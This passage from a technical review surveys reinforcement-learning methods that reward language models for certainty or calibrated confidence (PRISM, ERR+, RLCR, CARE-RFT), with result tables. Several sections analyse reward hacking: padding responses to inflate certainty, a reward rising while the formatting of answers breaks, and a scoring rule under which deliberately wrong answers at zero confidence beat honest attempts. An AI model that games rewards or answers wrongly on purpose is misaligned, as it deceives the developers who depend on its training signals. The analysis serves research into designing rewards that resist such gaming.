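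Padding could still defeat the method. If a model doubles the length of a response by adding text that is more certain than anything in the original, the padded version has a higher average in every window except the last, so it would beat the original by nine windows to none. Lu and colleagues' runs did not collapse this way, but they used models of at most 3 billion parameters and a small training set.

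### PRISM: adding a second model's judgment

*PRISM* combines self-certainty with a score from GenPRM-7B, a process reward model that generates reasoning before scoring each paragraph of a solution. The process score is the harmonic mean of the lowest paragraph score and a score for the whole response. If the paragraphs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and the whole response scores 0.9, the result is 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.45, so one bad paragraph lowers the score a lot.

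Self-certainty and the process score have different scales, so the method turns each into a GRPO advantage before adding them:

A = γ · A(self-certainty) + A(process score)

The weight γ sets how much self-certainty counts. Training doesn't require correct answers, but it requires the second model, which has more than twice as many parameters as the smaller model it trained.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-17k. The table gives each final checkpoint's accuracy in per cent. Minerva Math is a set of university-level science and mathematics problems.

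| Reward | 3B: GSM8K | 3B: MATH500 | 3B: Minerva | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MATH500 | 7B: Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 | 57.1 | 61.4 | 12.1 |
| Self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 46.6 | 69.8 | 36.8 |
| Process score | 74.6 | 62.0 | 0.4 | 51.4 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| Both (PRISM) | 82.3 | 63.6 | 29.4 | 84.3 | 73.2 | 37.9 |
| Correct answers | 84.6 | 67.2 | 25.7 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 34.2 |

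*PRISM* reports an average improvement of 34% over Intuitor, measured in percentage points. Most of that gain comes from the 3-billion-parameter model, whose Intuitor run had collapsed. On the larger model, the average lead was 14 points, nearly all of it from GSM8K.

The process score also failed when the researchers used it alone. Measured accuracy dropped suddenly during training while the score kept rising, because the model stopped putting its answers in a box. Self-certainty encourages the model to use the box, so it may mainly contribute formatting to the combined reward rather than evidence about which answers are right.

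Self-certainty was also a more useful monitor after training with the combined reward. *PRISM* reports effect sizes equivalent to AUROC on MATH500. On the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, self-certainty scored 0.44, slightly worse than chance, while the process score reached 0.89. Self-certainty scored 0.59 on the collapsed Intuitor model and 0.77 on the model trained with both rewards. These figures compare answers to different questions, so they partly reflect how hard the questions were.

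PRISM can only be as reliable as its process reward model, GenPRM-7B. If GenPRM-7B misses a type of error, training can reinforce that error, and PRISM offers no guarantee against reward hacking.

### ERR+: a certainty bonus for correct answers only

A system that has the correct answers can use them to decide when certainty should count. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, noticed that a model's entropy drops more often and more sharply in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. They reward these drops, so the model can be uncertain while it explores as long as it later settles on an approach. For a solution with T tokens of reasoning, the score is

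score = Σₜ max(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − ε, 0) / log(T + 1)

Here Hₜ is the entropy at token t, and ε = 0.01 filters out tiny changes. A correct response gets a reward of 1 plus 0.3 times the score, up to a maximum of 1.5. An incorrect response gets 0.1 regardless of how its entropy changes, so a confident mistake earns no bonus. A second phase of training rewards correct responses that are shorter than others to the same question.

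Jiang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K and tested it on five benchmarks. Their headline average of 68.4% comes from the best of four runs. The mean of the four was 66.1%, compared with 64.2% for ordinary GRPO, and responses were about a fifth shorter. Accuracy was also two to three points higher than with GRPO on three larger models.

It is unclear how much the entropy bonus contributed. After the first phase, GSM8K responses averaged 1,612 tokens, with entropy drops totalling 280.8. The formula gives a score of about 38 for these averages, but a correct response needs only 1.67 to reach the maximum reward of 1.5. Nearly all correct responses would therefore get the same reward, and the bonus could not favour one over another. However, changing the denominator had a large effect on accuracy, so the code may differ from the description.

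Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned to raise its entropy just to lower it again, but their checks can't rule this out. They found that total rises stayed about equal to total drops, but this is true of any long response, because the difference between the totals is the difference between the first and last entropy values. The number of switches between rising and falling entropy fell from 1,013 to 610 per response, but responses also got shorter, and the rate per token barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.46.

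### RLCR: why honest confidence pays

The methods so far reward certainty under some conditions. Another approach rewards a model for stating how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

reward = o − (q − o)²

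where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, used as a penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The maximum is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.7, for example, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.40.

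Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed relevant paragraphs from some questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The last two columns of the table show averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
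|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, probability of the answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence every time, since its ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is 0.50. RLCR corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the improvement comes from learning the average success rate. A model that always stated 62% would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR.

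On HotpotQA, the model's internal probability for the answer tokens was badly calibrated but ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers better on the other datasets, but its expected calibration error (ECE) there was still high, at 0.21.

Giving the RLVR model the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. Like RLVR, however, RLCR needs a correct answer for every training question.

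### When a wrong answer pays

A small change to this reward can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. If the reward is only the Brier penalty, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average even when it states a confidence of 0.7. If it gives answers it knows are wrong and states a confidence of 0, it loses nothing and is perfectly calibrated, although its answers are useless.

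Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Suppose a stated confidence c earns f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. A reward scheme is non-hackable in their sense if it meets three conditions:

- Higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
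- c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0 for every c, which makes honest confidence optimal.
- A right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one even at the lowest confidence, so the model never gains by lowering its chance of being right.

RLCR meets these conditions, but a version that doubles the Brier penalty does not. With a penalty of weight k, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right gets an average reward of p − k·p(1 − p). For p = 0.3, this is +0.09 when k = 1 and −0.12 when k = 2. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0, so under the double penalty it gets a higher reward than an honest attempt whenever p is below one half.

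Tan and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed and on two sets of mathematics problems, DeepMath and BigMath. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
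| Correctness, double Brier penalty | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness, single Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 31.2 |

The double penalty did the most relative damage on hard questions, as the calculation predicts. Some models ended up writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This may be a sensible response when the necessary paragraph is missing, but the reward counts it as wrong. On BigMath the same penalty did almost no harm, so a model with an incentive to answer wrongly won't necessarily learn to do so.

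Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training either. One non-hackable scheme, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + log(1 − c), punishes overconfidence especially hard. Training with it gave only 29.2% accuracy on the hard DeepMath problems, against 41.9% when only correctness was rewarded. The conditions describe which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not reach that behaviour.

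### Matching an internal signal instead of raising it

Answering wrongly on purpose is impossible if the answers are already fixed. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, generate the answers first and then train the model only to state its uncertainty about them. An internal signal supplies the target:

1. The original model samples several responses to each question. The system represents their meanings as vectors and computes an entropy that is higher when the meanings are more varied.
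2. Platt scaling turns this entropy s into a probability of error, σ(A·s + B). Fitting the two numbers A and B requires some answers already marked right or wrong.
3. The model reads the question and its answer, reasons about its uncertainty, and states a probability of error u. GRPO rewards it with 1 − max(0.05, |u − target|).

The model can't increase its reward by becoming more certain, because the target comes from the original model and doesn't change during training. After training, it needs only one estimate per answer instead of several sampled responses.

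Jenane and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions, and on GSM8K, which was not part of the training.

| Method | ECE, factual | AUROC, factual | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Original model with reasoning | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
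| Entropy target | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

The entropy target gave much better calibration than the Brier reward but no better ranking. A graded target may be easier to learn from than right-or-wrong outcomes. The method also needs fewer labels than RLCR, because it uses labels only to set A and B.

But like agreement, the target can't reveal a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Platt scaling can't correct this, because it changes the confidence scores but not their order. The test covers only one model, so it is unclear how well the GSM8K result would carry over to other models.

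### CARE-RFT: a penalty that allows confident changes

Training on correct answers can also damage calibration, and a KL penalty limits the damage but holds back accuracy. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, looked for a penalty with a better trade-off. The ordinary penalty averages log(π / π_ref) over the tokens the model might choose, where π is the token's current probability and π_ref its probability under the reference model. It can become very large for a token that the reference model considered unlikely. CARE-RFT replaces the ratio inside the logarithm with

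π / (α·π + (1 − α)·π_ref)

With α = 0.8, the logarithm can't exceed log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.9, the ordinary logarithm is 6.8, while the new one is 0.22. The model can therefore adopt a new line of reasoning with little penalty if that reasoning consistently earns rewards.

The next table compares the penalties for GRPO with correct answers on two Qwen2.5 models. A MATH problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is right. ECE uses agreement across ten samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers.

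| Penalty | 3B: MATH | 3B: TruthfulQA | 3B: ECE | 7B: MATH | 7B: TruthfulQA | 7B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 0.089 |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 | 72.4% | 41.2% | 0.145 |
| Ordinary KL | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 | 60.2% | 57.6% | 0.095 |
| CARE-RFT | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 | 69.9% | 55.7% | 0.086 |

CARE-RFT kept most of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the calibration. Results were similar with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. The CARE-RFT penalty and the ordinary penalty both used β = 0.04, but the CARE-RFT penalty is weaker at that value. Li, Cao and colleagues did not test whether the ordinary penalty with a smaller β would give the same trade-off.

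CARE-RFT also did not combine its new penalty with a confidence reward, and doing so could be risky. When the reward is based on correct answers, it makes sense to let the model become confident in whatever training reinforces. But a confidence reward can also reinforce wrong answers and padding, and CARE-RFT's penalty would limit those changes less than the ordinary penalty would.
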